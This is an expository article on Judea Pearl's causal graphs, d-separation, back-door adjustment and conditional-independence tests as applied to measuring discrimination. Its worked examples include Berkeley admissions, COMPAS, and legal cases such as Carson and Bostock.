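# Pearl's causal criteria in the analysis of discrimination: conditional independence, back-door adjustment and uncertain graphs

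## What are Pearl's rules, and what do they let an analyst conclude?

Studies of discrimination usually begin with a difference in outcomes between groups. For example, an employer hires a smaller share of Black applicants than of white applicants, or a university admits men at a higher rate than women. The difference could arise because the decision-maker used race or sex, or because the groups differ in something else the decision-maker considered. Judea Pearl, a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, developed graphical rules for separating such explanations. An analyst draws a diagram of which variables may affect which, then uses the rules to determine whether the available data can answer a causal question and, if so, how to calculate the answer. Researchers in statistics and machine learning now use these rules to define and measure discrimination, both in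 human decisions and in the outputs of predictive models.

The analyst has to supply the diagram from knowledge of how the decisions were made, because the rules do not provide it. A wrong diagram can give wrong answers however much data there is.

### Structural models and causal graphs

A structural causal model is a list of equations describing how each variable gets its value from its causes. *The Do-Calculus Revisited* (Pearl, 2012) defines it by four components: background variables U, which stand for factors outside the model; the observed variables; a function for each observed variable, which computes its value from some of the others and from U; and a probability distribution over U.

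*Causal Fairness Analysis* (Plečko and Bareinboim, 2022) gives a small example based on admissions to the University of California, Berkeley, in the 1970s. The protected attribute X, the characteristic on which someone alleges discrimination, is sex (1 for men). W is the department an applicant chooses (1 for sciences, 0 for arts and humanities), and Y is admission.

- X = 1 with probability 0.5
- W = 1 with probability 0.5 + 0.2X
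- Y = 1 with probability 0.1 + 0·X + 0.7W

The background variables are the random draws behind each line. The admission rate is 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.7, or 59%, for men and 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.5, or 45%, for women. The raw gap, P(y | x1) − P(y | x0), is therefore 14 percentage points, which matches the real Berkeley data, even though sex has no weight in the third equation. At a second, hypothetical university, men and women choose departments alike, and being male adds 0.14 to any applicant's chance of admission. The raw gap there is also 14 points, so an analyst who has data only on sex and admission cannot tell the two universities apart.

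A causal graph represents such equations without their numbers. It has an arrow from each variable to every variable whose equation may use it, and it has no cycles. The arrows in the Berkeley graph are X → W, W → Y and X → Y. The graph includes X → Y even though its coefficient is zero, because an arrow means only that an effect is possible. The analyst makes assumptions by leaving arrows out. Omitting X → Y would mean asserting that admissions officers certainly did not respond to sex at all in any department.

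An analyst also draws a double-headed arrow between two variables when something unrecorded may influence both. Leaving that arrow out assumes that they have no hidden common cause. In the Berkeley graph, the missing double-headed arrow between W and Y means that no unrecorded factor, such as the quality of an applicant's schooling, is assumed to affect both the choice of department and the admission decision. A graph with more arrows makes fewer assumptions, but it usually supports fewer conclusions.

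### Chains, forks and colliders

Even without numbers, a graph implies that some variables are statistically independent of others. An analyst can work out which ones by looking at just three arrangements of arrows.

In a chain, A → B → C, A affects C through B. A and C are associated, but the association disappears once the analyst conditions on B, which means comparing only cases with the same value of B. The same is true in a fork, A ← B → C, where B causes both A and C. For example, hot weather raises both ice cream sales and violent crime, so the two rise together, but among days with the same temperature, ice cream sales don't help predict crime.

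The collider, A → B ← C, works the opposite way, since A and C are independent until someone conditions on B. Suppose two fair coins are tossed independently, and a bell rings whenever at least one lands heads. Among the tosses where the bell rang, the first coin is heads two times in three, but if the second coin is tails, the first must be heads. Once the common effect is known, learning about one cause changes the probability of the other. Conditioning on something further downstream, such as an unreliable witness's report of the bell, also makes the causes dependent, but more weakly.

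Pearl's test of d-separation (the d is for "directional") combines these three cases. DAGitty's *d-Separation Without Tears*, a tutorial adapted from Pearl's book *Causality*, presents it as a set of rules for tracing paths, where a path is any unbroken sequence of arrows, whichever way they point. A set of variables blocks a path in either of two situations:

- the path has a chain or a fork whose middle variable is in the set;
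- the path has a collider, and neither the collider nor any of its effects is in the set.

If a set of variables blocks every path between two other variables, it d-separates them, and they are independent given that set in every distribution consistent with the graph. If any path stays open, they are almost always dependent given that set; the exceptions occur only when effects cancel exactly.

An invented hiring case illustrates the test. X is an applicant's ethnic group, Y is whether an employer hires the applicant, and three paths connect X and Y.

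- X ← U → Z → Y. Family history U, which nobody recorded, bears both on ethnic group and on Z, the region where the applicant grew up. The employer prefers some regions.
- X → W → Y. Ethnic group affects access to qualifications W, and the employer rewards qualifications.
- X → C ← T → Y. A charity awards scholarships C partly for talent T and partly by ethnic group. The employer notices talent at the interview but never learns of the scholarship.

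There is no arrow from X to Y, so this employer does not respond to ethnic group as such. If the analyst conditions on nothing, the first two paths are open and the third is closed at the collider C, so hiring rates will differ between the groups. Conditioning on region closes the first path but leaves the second open. Conditioning on both region and qualifications leaves all three paths closed. {Z, W} then d-separates X from Y, and the graph implies that the employer hires applicants with the same region and qualifications at the same rate in both groups. If the data show different rates, some part of the graph is wrong.

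If the analyst also controls for scholarships, the third path opens. Among scholarship holders, members of the group the charity favours needed less talent to win, so an employer who sees talent will hire them less often. This creates a hiring gap between the groups that is unrelated to the employer's view of ethnicity. Adding talent to the controls closes the path again. Controlling for every available variable is therefore a bad rule, and the analyst needs the graph to see where it fails. A graph that passes its tests may still be false, because other graphs can imply the same independences (such graphs are called Markov equivalent).

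### Seeing and doing

Independence describes the data as they are, while causal claims concern what would happen if something changed. Pearl writes causal claims with a separate symbol, do(x). P(y | x) is the share of people with outcome y among those who have X = x. P(y | do(x)) is the share that would have outcome y if everyone in the population had X set to x. Pearl, Glymour and Jewell (2016), in *The Effects of Interventions*, describe setting X this way as surgery on the graph, in which the analyst deletes every arrow into X, fixes the value of X, and leaves all the other equations unchanged. In the hiring case, this deletes the arrow from U to X, which removes the association through region but keeps the effect through qualifications.

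Nobody can run this experiment on race or sex, so the quantity has to come from ordinary data if it is to come at all. The back-door criterion is the main tool for that. A back-door path is a path between X and Y that begins with an arrow into X, like the one through family history and region. A set of variables Z satisfies the criterion if it meets two conditions:

1. No variable in Z is an effect of X, whether immediate or further down the line.
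2. Z blocks every back-door path between X and Y.

When both hold, the causal quantity follows in three lines.

P(y | do(x)) = Σz P(y | do(x), z) P(z | do(x))

= Σz P(y | do(x), z) P(z)

= Σz P(y | x, z) P(z)

The first line splits the population by the value of Z and is true of any probability distribution. The second uses condition 1, because setting X cannot change the distribution of something that X does not affect. The third uses condition 2. With the back-door paths closed, any association left between X and Y within a level of Z is due to X's effect on Y, so observing X at x and setting it to x give the same distribution of Y. The last line contains only observable quantities, but it requires each group to have members at every value of Z, since otherwise P(y | x, z) is undefined for some z.

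The raw rate, P(y | x) = Σz P(y | x, z) P(z | x), differs from the back-door formula only in its weights. It weights a group's rate at each value of Z by that value's share of the group, whereas back-door adjustment uses the value's share of the whole population.

A worked example in Pearl, Glymour and Jewell shows how much this matters. X is a drug, Y is recovery and Z is sex, in 700 patients. Among men, 93% of those who took the drug recovered, compared with 87% of those who did not. Among women, the rates were 73% and 69%. Patients who took the drug recovered more often within each sex but less often overall, about 78% against 83%, because women recovered less often than men and made up most of those who took it. Weighting the rates for each sex by its share of the patients (357 men and 343 women) gives a recovery rate of 83.2% with the drug and 78.2% without, a benefit of five percentage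 points.

If the variable is blood pressure measured after treatment instead of sex, the advice reverses. The drug affects blood pressure, so condition 1 rules out adjusting for it, and the overall comparison is the right one. The numbers could be the same in both cases, so the data alone cannot show which comparison is right. That depends on the direction of the arrow between the drug and the other variable.

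In the hiring case, {Z} satisfies the criterion even though family history, the actual cause of X on that path, was not recorded. Qualifications and scholarships both fail condition 1. {Z, T} also satisfies the criterion, and since the causal effect is a single number, adjusting for either set must give the same answer. If the two estimates differ by more than chance, the graph needs revising. A rule of never adjusting for colliders would also fail. Pearl, Glymour and Jewell draw a graph in which one variable is a collider on one back-door path and a common cause on another, so every valid set must include it and another variable that closes the path it opens.

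### Identification

A causal quantity is identified when the graph and the observed distribution together determine its value. In Pearl's definition, any two models that satisfy the assumptions and produce the same observed distribution must also give the quantity the same value.

The simplest case in which a causal effect can't be identified has X → Y and a hidden U that affects both. Let U be a fair coin. In one model, X copies U and Y copies X. In another, X and Y both copy U. X and Y always match in both models, so the observed data are identical. But if X is set to 1, Y equals 1 for everybody in the first model and for only half the population in the second. Both models fit the graph, and no amount of data can distinguish them. Since more data only reduce sampling error, the analyst has to determine whether an effect is identifiable before estimating it.

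The back-door criterion is sufficient for identification but not necessary. In 1995 Pearl introduced the do-calculus, three rules for rewriting expressions that contain do(x). These rules can identify some effects that back-door adjustment cannot, for instance in some graphs where a hidden common cause rules out back-door adjustment but a measured mediator carries the whole effect. *Pearl's Calculus of Intervention Is Complete* (Huang and Valtorta, 2012) proved that the rules suffice to derive every effect that observational data and a graph identify. *On the Incompleteness of do-calculus for Universal Identifiability* (Kivva, Novik and Kiyavash, 2026) confirmed this result but showed that the rules do not always suffice when the analyst has to combine an arbitrary collection of partial datasets.

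### Three levels of question

Pearl's framework sorts questions into three levels. Questions of association concern patterns in the data, such as how much more often men are admitted than women. Questions of intervention concern what would happen across a population if someone changed a variable. Counterfactual questions concern particular cases that have already happened, such as whether a woman whom Berkeley rejected would have been admitted had she been a man. To answer a counterfactual question, the analyst keeps the person's background factors u as they were, sets X (here, sex) to the other value and solves the model's equations again for the outcome, written Yx(u).

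The third level requires more information than the second, as the Berkeley equations show. Suppose each applicant has one fixed draw for choosing a department and one for admission, whatever their sex. Then 14% of applicants would be rejected as women and admitted as men, all of them because they would have chosen a different department. Now suppose each applicant has separate, independent draws as a man and as a woman. The admission rates under intervention are still 59% for men and 45% for women, but the share who would be rejected as women and admitted as men rises to 0.55 × 0.59, about 32%. Another 18% would be admitted as women and rejected as men. Even a perfect experiment on sex could not distinguish these two cases, because it could not observe the same applicant both as a man and as a woman.

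According to the causal hierarchy theorem, which Plečko and Bareinboim cite, observational data alone almost never determine the counterfactual distribution, so an analyst also needs assumptions. The assumptions in a causal graph are often enough to determine averages over a group, but seldom enough to determine what would have happened to a named individual.

### The standard fairness model

Specifying every arrow among dozens of variables is hard, and much of it is unnecessary. Plečko and Bareinboim propose a template, the standard fairness model, that only requires the analyst to sort the variables into four groups. They illustrate it with the Berkeley data and with COMPAS, a risk-scoring tool used in the courts of Broward County, Florida.

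| Group | Role | Berkeley | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | protected attribute | sex | race |
| Z | confounders: associated with X, not caused by it, and affecting the outcome | none | age, sex |
| W | mediators: X may affect them, and they may affect the outcome | department | juvenile offences, prior offences, degree of charge |
| Y | outcome | admission | high-risk classification |

Arrows run from X to W and Y, from Z to W and Y, and from W to Y. A double-headed arrow joins X and Z, since the two may share hidden causes. Inside each group the template is silent: age may affect prior offences through any number of steps, and nobody has to draw them. (Where the outcome is a model's prediction, as with COMPAS, fairness researchers often write Ŷ to keep it apart from what the person actually went on to do.)

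Every back-door path from X passes through Z, so by the back-door criterion, adjusting for Z but not W gives the total effect of X on Y. In Broward County, the tool classified non-white defendants as high-risk 9 percentage points more often than white defendants. The template splits that gap into a spurious part, due to differences in age and sex, and the effects of race, which may be direct or run through the criminal record.

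The template's only double-headed arrow is between X and Z, which rules out hidden common causes of other pairs of variables, such as prior offences and the risk score. Whether a variable is a confounder or a mediator can also be contentious. Plečko and Bareinboim list zip code among their examples of confounders. But where housing discrimination has steered people into neighbourhoods by race, zip code is an effect of race and therefore a mediator, so adjusting for it would remove part of the effect under study.

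### Why discrimination is a causal question

Courts were asking counterfactual questions before fairness researchers took up causal graphs. In *Carson v. Bethlehem Steel Corporation* (1996), a white employee claimed that her employer had fired her because of her race, although another white worker replaced her. The Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that the replacement's race did not settle the matter. The central question was whether the employer would have done the same if the employee's race had been different and "everything else had remained the same". The judges imagined a firm that keeps Black workers ranked in the top quarter of its staff and white workers ranked in the top half. A Black worker at the 60th percentile would lose a job that a white worker of equal rank would keep, which is discrimination regardless of who replaces the Black worker. Carson lost because she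 lacked evidence that race was the reason for her dismissal.

The Supreme Court of the United States took a similar approach in *Bostock v. Clayton County, Georgia* (2020). Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to act "because of" sex or race, and the Court read those words as a but-for test, under which a judge asks whether the decision would have been different if one factor had changed and the rest had stayed the same. Sex need not be the only cause or the main one. National Law Review's *‘But-For’ Causation Under Bostock* notes that the Court had unanimously required but-for causation a few months earlier for race claims under the Civil Rights Act of 1866. European law also includes a hypothetical comparison. The Racial Equality Directive, quoted in *Price discrimination, algorithmic decision-making, and European non-discrimination law* (2025), defines direct discrimination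 by how another person "is, has been or would be treated" in a comparable situation.

The law only partly matches the counterfactual test. Since 1991 a Title VII plaintiff can also win by showing that race or sex was a "motivating factor", and the Supreme Court of the United States acknowledged in *Bostock* that an employer can be liable under that standard even if the decision would have been the same. Disparate impact, which European law calls indirect discrimination, concerns neutral-looking practices that put one group at a disadvantage without adequate justification. In these cases a court has to answer the causal question of what the practice does to the group and make a non-causal judgment about whether the reasons for it are good enough.

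Even under the but-for test, someone must decide what "everything else" includes. An employee's race may have affected their schooling and earlier jobs long before they applied. Pearl, in *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2013), quotes the *Carson* sentence as a question about the direct effect of race on the hiring decision, with the applicant's qualifications unchanged. On that reading, an employer who ignores race but rewards qualifications that race has shaped does not discriminate in the *Carson* sense, even if race has a large total effect on who gets hired.

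## Can a test of conditional independence show discrimination?

If the *Carson* question is about the direct effect of race, an analyst needs a way to find that effect in ordinary records, which contain only who applied, what qualifications they had and whom the employer hired. The usual approach is to test whether the decision is independent of the protected attribute, often among people who are alike in some other respect. Most fairness criteria that researchers apply to predictive models are also independence statements.

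### Fairness criteria as independence statements

Suppose a lender approves loans according to a model's prediction Ŷ, and Y is whether the applicant would repay. Demographic parity requires Ŷ to be independent of group membership X, so the lender approves the same share of each group. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) proposed equalized odds, which requires Ŷ to be independent of X given Y. The lender then approves the same share of each group among people who would repay, and also among people who would not. Sufficiency requires Y to be independent of X given Ŷ, so that people with the same prediction repay at the same rate regardless of group. Calibration by group also requires this rate to equal the predicted probability of repayment. Conditional parity requires Ŷ to be independent of X given variables that the analyst chooses, such as income.

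Baer, Gilbert and Wells (2019) describe how two of these criteria figured in the dispute over the COMPAS risk scores in *Fairness criteria through the lens of directed acyclic graphical models*. The news organisation ProPublica objected that the tool's error rates differed by race, which violates equalized odds. Northpointe, the tool's maker, replied that its scores were calibrated by race, which satisfies sufficiency. Both statements can be true, because the two criteria conflict whenever groups have different outcome rates and prediction is imperfect. Equalized odds implies P(x | y, ŷ) = P(x | y), and sufficiency implies P(x | y, ŷ) = P(x | ŷ). If every combination of y and ŷ occurs, then P(x | y) = P(x | ŷ) for every combination, so both sides must be constant. X is then independent of Y, which means the groups have the same outcome rate.

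The causal graph determines which criteria a predictor can be expected to meet. In the graph X → W → Y, X is group, W is income and Y is repayment. A model that computes its prediction Ŷ from W alone adds the arrow W → Ŷ. In an invented population, 95% of high earners, 80% of middle earners and 50% of low earners repay, and these rates are the same in both groups. Group 1 is 40% high, 20% middle and 40% low earners, and group 0 is 10% high, 20% middle and 70% low earners. The lender approves high and middle earners.

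| Criterion | Guaranteed by the graph? | Group 1 and group 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity: Ŷ independent of X | no | approved: 60% and 30% |
| Equalized odds: Ŷ independent of X given Y | no | approved among those who would repay: 73% and 42% |
| Sufficiency: Y independent of X given Ŷ | no | repaying among those approved: 90% and 85% |
| Conditional parity: Ŷ independent of X given W | yes | approved within each income level: identical |

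Demographic parity fails because the path X → W → Ŷ is open. Conditioning on Y does not close this path, since Y is not on it, so equalized odds fails too. The graph does not imply sufficiency either, because Ŷ does not block the path X → W → Y. Sufficiency would still hold if the lender gave each applicant a score equal to the repayment rate at their income level.

This lender fails three of the four criteria without using group membership. It passes conditional parity, correctly, since group membership has no direct effect on its decisions, but only because the analyst conditioned on the right variable. A lender who chose an income requirement because few members of one group could meet it would also pass this test.

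### Two scenarios with the same data

Hardt and colleagues call a criterion oblivious if it depends only on the joint distribution of the protected attribute, the outcome and the prediction. They built two scenarios that no oblivious criterion can distinguish, although a lender's conduct looks different in each. In both, X is 1 for half the population and −1 for the rest, Y is 1 for people who would repay and −1 for the others, and the lender uses the score S that best predicts repayment.

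In the profiling scenario, the graph is X → Y → F. The probability of Y = y in group x is 1/(1 + e^(−2xy)), so 88% of one group would repay and 12% of the other. F is a record of financial activity, equal to Y plus standard normal noise. The best score is S = X + F, so the lender adds a point to the record of everyone in one group and subtracts a point from everyone in the other.

In the income scenario, the graph is X → W → Y. W is income on an arbitrary scale, and the probability of repayment is 1/(1 + e^(−2w)), whatever the applicant's group. The best score is S = W, and the lender ignores group membership.

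The joint distribution of X, S and Y is P(x) P(s | x) P(y | x, s), and all three factors match:

- P(x) is one half in both scenarios.
- In the profiling scenario, the scores in group x form a bell curve centred on x + 1 for people who would repay and another centred on x − 1 for the rest. Hardt and colleagues gave incomes in the income scenario exactly this mixture.
- In the profiling scenario, the odds of repayment given x and f are e^(2x) × e^(2f), or e^(2s). The odds in the income scenario are also e^(2s).

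If the lender approves everyone with a score above zero, it approves 98% of the people who would repay in one group and 50% in the other. Equalized odds therefore fails in both scenarios. Sufficiency holds in both, since 73% of people with a score of 0.5 would repay, whatever their group. Any other criterion computed from these three variables must also have the same result in both scenarios.

Correcting the score doesn't resolve the ambiguity. The corrected score, S − X, satisfies equalized odds in both scenarios. In the profiling scenario it equals F, so the correction stops the lender from using group membership. In the income scenario it equals W − X, so the correction makes the lender start using group membership, and two people with the same income get different scores if they belong to different groups.

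Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017), in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, turned this example into a theorem about causal graphs. They let the analyst decide in advance which variables, such as income, may legitimately carry the influence of X. Even with those variables chosen, no observational criterion can determine in general whether X also influences the best predictor along some other path. Recording every feature doesn't help, because a dataset with X, F and W, where W = X + F, fits both graphs.

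One could object that the example is contrived, because the two graphs are not Markov equivalent and would normally produce different independences. Here they produce the same ones only because some independences hold by numerical coincidence. In the profiling scenario, X directly affects Y, yet the two are independent given the score S. S is a collider between X and F, and conditioning on it creates an association that exactly offsets the effect of X on Y.

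Kilbertus and colleagues reply that such coincidences arise naturally when people design predictors. They are right about this independence, because if a score makes the best use of X, X gives no further information about Y once the score is known. The bell curves aren't essential either. For any score with this property, one can write down an income scenario with the same distribution of X, S and Y. An auditor needs to know how the lender computes the score and what its inputs measure, and no amount of outcome data can replace that knowledge.

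### Effects that cancel

Human decisions can also produce independence by cancellation. Suppose an employer's decisions follow these invented equations, where W is a qualification and Y is being hired:

- W = 1 with probability 0.4 + 0.2X
- Y = 1 with probability 0.2 + 0.5W − 0.1X

Members of group 1 are 20 percentage points more likely to have the qualification, which raises the chance of being hired by 50 points, so the mediated effect of belonging to group 1 is +10 points. The direct effect is −10 points. The employer therefore hires 40% of each group, the raw gap is zero, and demographic parity holds. However, it hires 60% of qualified applicants from group 1 and 70% from group 0, and 10% and 20% of unqualified applicants.

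A distribution is faithful to a graph if every independence in it follows from d-separation. The employer's distribution is unfaithful because X and Y are independent even though two open paths connect them. *A Weaker Faithfulness Assumption based on Triple Interactions* (2020) gives a standard example from the philosopher Germund Hesslow. Birth control pills raise the risk of thrombosis directly but lower it by preventing pregnancy, which also causes thrombosis. If the two effects cancel, pills and thrombosis are independent overall but dependent given pregnancy. The collider graph pills → pregnancy ← thrombosis implies the same pattern, so independence tests alone can't detect the cancellation. In the hiring case, the matching collider graph would require being hired to affect an applicant's earlier qualifications. An analyst who knows the order of events can rule that graph out and so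 detect the problem.

Baer and colleagues consider exact cancellation unusual unless someone has carefully constructed the variables. This is more reassuring about an employer with no reason to balance one effect against another than about a model trained to equalise approval rates, because that training pushes the effects towards such a balance. Plečko and Bareinboim proved that training a model to a raw gap of zero is almost never enough to limit its separate causal effects.

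Near-cancellation is more common, and in a limited sample it can have the same result. If the mediated effect were +9 points instead of +10, the raw gap would be one point. Detecting a one-point gap with 80% probability at the usual 5% significance level takes about 38,000 people in each group, compared with about 380 for a ten-point gap. Statisticians therefore sometimes assume strong faithfulness, which *Relaxing Faithfulness with Intervention-Only Causal Discovery* (2026) describes as requiring every connected pair of variables to have a correlation above some fixed minimum.

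### From "no difference" to "no direct effect"

Conditioning on W revealed the employer's direct effect, so "Y is independent of X given W" is a better test than demographic parity. It is also stricter than testing whether the average direct effect is zero, which could be true even if one department favoured men and another favoured women. But independence supports the conclusion that there is no direct effect only under further assumptions.

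One assumption of the test is that no hidden common causes connect X with Y or W with Y. If confounders Z are measured, the analyst conditions on them along with W. Suppose members of a group need one more point of ability than others to obtain the same qualification, because their schools were worse. The employer judges ability at an interview and deducts one point from every member of the group. Among people with equal qualifications, group members have one more point of ability but lose it to the deduction, so the employer hires them at the same rate as others. The analyst, who has no record of ability, finds independence despite a real penalty. If the employer dropped the penalty, the analyst would find a difference and might conclude that the employer favoured the group.

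A hidden cause of X and Y can also conceal an effect. *Statistical and Causal Robustness for Causal Null Hypothesis Tests* (2023) gives a linear model in which a hidden confounder contributes −2 and cancels a true effect of 2.

There must also be no exact cancellation, which can occur even without a hidden common cause. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (Bhadane, Mooij and colleagues, 2025) gives a model that amounts to admission by coin toss. Within each department, one sex is admitted on heads and the other on tails. Both have a 50% chance, so admission is independent of sex given department. Yet every rejected applicant would have been admitted if their sex had been different and their department and coin toss the same. They would all therefore satisfy a but-for test of the kind used in *Bostock*, although no comparison of admission rates could reveal this.

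Bhadane and colleagues conclude that, without hidden common causes, rejecting conditional independence establishes unfairness in the sense of a direct effect, while failing to reject it leaves fairness "undecidable". The conclusion from a rejection doesn't require faithfulness, because a graph without the arrow X → Y implies conditional independence for any parameter values. It does require W to include every mediator, since an effect through an unrecorded one would look direct. If W and Y may share a hidden cause, conditional independence is no longer the right condition to test, and only weaker inequalities can be tested.

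### Limits of the tests themselves

So far we have assumed that the analyst knows the true distribution. With only a sample, the difficulty of the test depends on whether W is discrete or continuous. If W takes only a few values, as department does, the analyst can compare the groups within each value and combine the results. If W is continuous, such as exact income, almost no two people share a value, so the analyst has almost nobody to compare directly.

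*The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* (Shah and Peters, 2018) proves that the problem of testing conditional independence has no general solution when W is continuous. If a test wrongly rejects at most 5% of the time for every distribution in which conditional independence holds, it also rejects at most 5% of the time for every distribution in which conditional independence fails. The test is then no better at detecting dependence than ignoring the data and rejecting at random 5% of the time. The result still holds when X is only a group label.

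The proof starts with any distribution in which Y depends on X given W. It then alters each W very slightly, by writing the value of X into its distant decimal places. The altered W determines X, so X adds no information and Y is independent of X given the altered W. The two datasets are almost identical, so a test must reject independence about equally often on both. Because independence holds in the altered data, the test may reject at most 5% of the time there, and so it can reject no more often on the original data.

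No employer bases decisions on the thirtieth decimal place of an income. Analysts escape the theorem by assuming that such things don't happen, for example that applicants with nearly equal incomes have nearly equal chances. Shah and Peters propose a test that makes this assumption explicit. The analyst fits one curve f predicting X from W and another curve g predicting Y from W. For each person i, the analyst multiplies the two prediction errors:

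Rᵢ = (xᵢ − f(wᵢ)) (yᵢ − g(wᵢ))

The test statistic is √n times the mean of the Rᵢ, divided by their standard deviation. Under conditional independence it approximately follows a standard normal distribution, provided the curves are accurate enough that the product of their mean squared errors shrinks faster than 1/n. The test can miss an employer who penalises a group at low values of W and favours it at high ones, because the Rᵢ may average to zero.

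In practice, tests often find dependence that isn't there. *On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice* (He, Pogodin and colleagues, 2025) traces these false alarms, in a widely used family of tests, to errors in the fitted relationships with W. Suppose approval rates and the mix of groups both change sharply at the same income, and the fitted curves smooth over both changes. The leftover errors will then be correlated, and the test will indicate discrimination even if the lender considered only income. The paper also reports that tuning the tests to detect more real dependence tended to make false alarms more frequent. Sorting incomes into broad bands causes a similar problem, since the groups may still differ in income within a band.

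A test may also fail to reject conditional independence only because the sample is small. Suppose an employer considers 200 equally qualified applicants from each of two groups and hires 40% of one group and 37% of the other. The difference is not statistically significant, but its 95% confidence interval runs from about −7 to +13 percentage points. Even if every causal assumption holds, these data are compatible both with no direct effect and with a direct effect of more than ten points.

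## What does back-door adjustment measure when the cause is race or sex?

Analysts use tests of conditional independence to look for a direct effect of race or sex. Back-door adjustment is meant to measure the total effect, P(y | do(x1)) − P(y | do(x0)), which is the difference race or sex makes along all causal paths together. Back-door paths begin with an arrow into X, here race or sex, so the analyst first has to work out what could influence a characteristic that people have from birth.

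### What can influence race or sex

For sex, back-door adjustment usually makes little difference, because chance largely determines a child's sex, at about the same odds in rich and poor families and in every region. Family wealth affects a person's job prospects but not their sex, so it doesn't create a back-door path, and the raw gap equals the total effect. The standard fairness model therefore includes no confounders in the Berkeley admissions example. But where some parents abort female fetuses, a family's region and income can affect both a child's sex and the child's prospects, so the analyst should adjust for them.

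Race is different because a child's race depends on the parents' ancestry, which also affects where the family lives and how much it owns when the child is born. This gives the back-door path X ← U → Z → Y, where U is family history and Z is, for example, the family's wealth or region at that time. If one group's ancestors settled mostly where wages are low, its members may earn less today even if no employer responds to their race and their race has never affected their schooling.

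Researchers disagree about how much to adjust for social circumstances. *Relative Roles of Race Versus Socioeconomic Position in Studies of Health Inequalities* quotes the epidemiologists Kaufman and Cooper, who hold that a person's race comes before all of their measured social circumstances, so adjusting for those circumstances removes part of race's effect. The review itself treats socioeconomic position at birth as a possible confounder, because earlier history shaped it, and position in adulthood as usually a mediator. A child's race can't have affected what the parents owned before the child existed, but the parents' race may well have, and that matters for how one judges the adjusted gap.

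Sampling can also link X to other variables. Suppose a researcher recruits men of all ages but finds women through a register of recent graduates. The women in the sample will be younger, although sex has no effect on age. The path is X → S ← age → Y, where S is being in the sample. S is a collider, and analysing the sample conditions on it, which opens the path. Adjusting for age closes the path, although it isn't strictly a back-door path because it starts with an arrow out of X. Bias can be harder to correct in samples that an earlier decision has filtered, such as records of people already under arrest, because the data may lack the variables behind that decision.

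### Total and spurious effects in an example

Suppose that officials rate defendants as high-risk or not, and that the defendants come in equal numbers from two groups. The figures are invented.

| | Live in a disadvantaged neighbourhood | Rated high-risk there | Rated high-risk elsewhere | Rated high-risk overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 60% | 55% | 25% | 43% |
| Group 0 | 40% | 50% | 20% | 32% |

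The raw gap is 11 percentage points. Assume that neighbourhood is a confounder: defendants still live where their families lived when they were born, family history influenced both group and neighbourhood, and there are no other common causes. Half of all defendants live in a disadvantaged neighbourhood, so back-door adjustment gives each neighbourhood type a weight of one half:

P(y | do(x1)) = 0.5 × 55% + 0.5 × 25% = 40%

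P(y | do(x0)) = 0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × 20% = 35%

The total effect is 5 percentage points, and the other 6 points of the raw gap are spurious. Members of group 1 are 20 points more likely to live in a disadvantaged neighbourhood, and living there raises the chance of a high-risk rating by 30 points, whatever the group, so the spurious part is 20% of 30 points, or 6 points.

The 5 points are a total effect, which includes every causal path, and some of those paths may run through variables that aren't in the table. If the police stop members of group 1 more often, and officials count earlier stops against a defendant, all 5 points could arise without any official considering the defendant's group. How many of the 11 points are a causal effect depends on the assumed graph, and all 11 would be if group membership affected where people live.

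### Whether a spurious gap can be unfair

Calling the 6 points "spurious" suggests that they can be ignored. Traag and Waltman (2024), in *Causal foundations of bias, disparity and fairness*, come close to that position. They define a bias as a direct causal effect that is unjustified, and a disparity as a causal effect, direct or indirect, with at least one bias along its path. They leave the question of which effects are justified to ethics. Under these definitions, the 6 points would be neither a bias nor a disparity, because they aren't a causal effect of X.

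One of Traag and Waltman's own examples makes this hard to accept. In redlining, insurers and other firms refuse to serve certain areas, and because of segregation they mostly turn away people of one race. Traag and Waltman classify the result as a racial disparity if using the ZIP code is unjustified, or if people of that race were kept out of other neighbourhoods. But if the exclusion happened two generations ago and today's customers live where their grandparents had to live, the customers' own race did not put them there, so neighbourhood is a confounder. The result then no longer counts as a disparity, even though the insurer turns away the same people for the same reason.

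The 6 points are spurious only with respect to the child's own group. If the analyst adds the parents' group as a separate variable, with arrows to the child's group and to the neighbourhood, the 6 points can become an effect of the parents' group on the child's rating. Anyone who thinks that people should not be disadvantaged by discrimination against their parents has reason to object to those 6 points.

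Disparate impact law also doesn't depend on whether a disadvantage comes from a person's own race or from their family's history. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, which Traag and Waltman discuss, the employer required a high-school diploma that the business did not need, and this put applicants of some races at a disadvantage because fewer of them had diplomas.

Other spurious gaps are much easier to defend. If one group is younger because its families immigrated recently, and younger defendants do reoffend more often, a rating that uses age will produce a spurious gap without any injustice. Back-door adjustment can't distinguish this gap from one that arises because defendants' grandparents were shut out of better neighbourhoods, but it does help with choosing a remedy. Removing the 6 points would require officials to treat neighbourhood differently, or someone to change who lives where, while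 removing the 5 points would require a change in whatever carries the effect of group membership.

### "No causation without manipulation"

The calculation above compares a world in which everyone belongs to group 1 with a world in which everyone belongs to group 0. Some statisticians deny that this comparison makes sense for race. Paul Holland summed up the objection in 1986 as "no causation without manipulation". In the framework that he and Donald Rubin used, the effect of a treatment on a person is the difference between the person's potential outcomes with and without the treatment. A variable is a cause in this framework only if it could be the treatment in some experiment, even an impractical or unethical one.

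Marcellesi (2013), in *Is race a cause?*, reconstructs the argument that race isn't a cause. It starts from the premise that race is a necessary property of a person, so a person of one race could not have been of another. Any claim about what would have happened to that person as a member of another race is then at most trivially true. The effect of race on the person is therefore undefined, and since every cause must have a defined effect, race isn't a cause. Holland wrote that, as a white man, he found it "close to ridiculous" to ask what would have happened to him had he been Black.

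Marcellesi rejects two of the premises. The first is that every cause must have a defined effect in this framework. Holland thought that performance in primary school could not be a treatment in an experiment, yet it influences which secondary school a pupil attends. It seems better to conclude that the framework can't handle some real causes. The second premise is that race is a necessary property. Holland inferred this because an experiment on race is impossible, but something can be possible even if no experimenter could bring it about.

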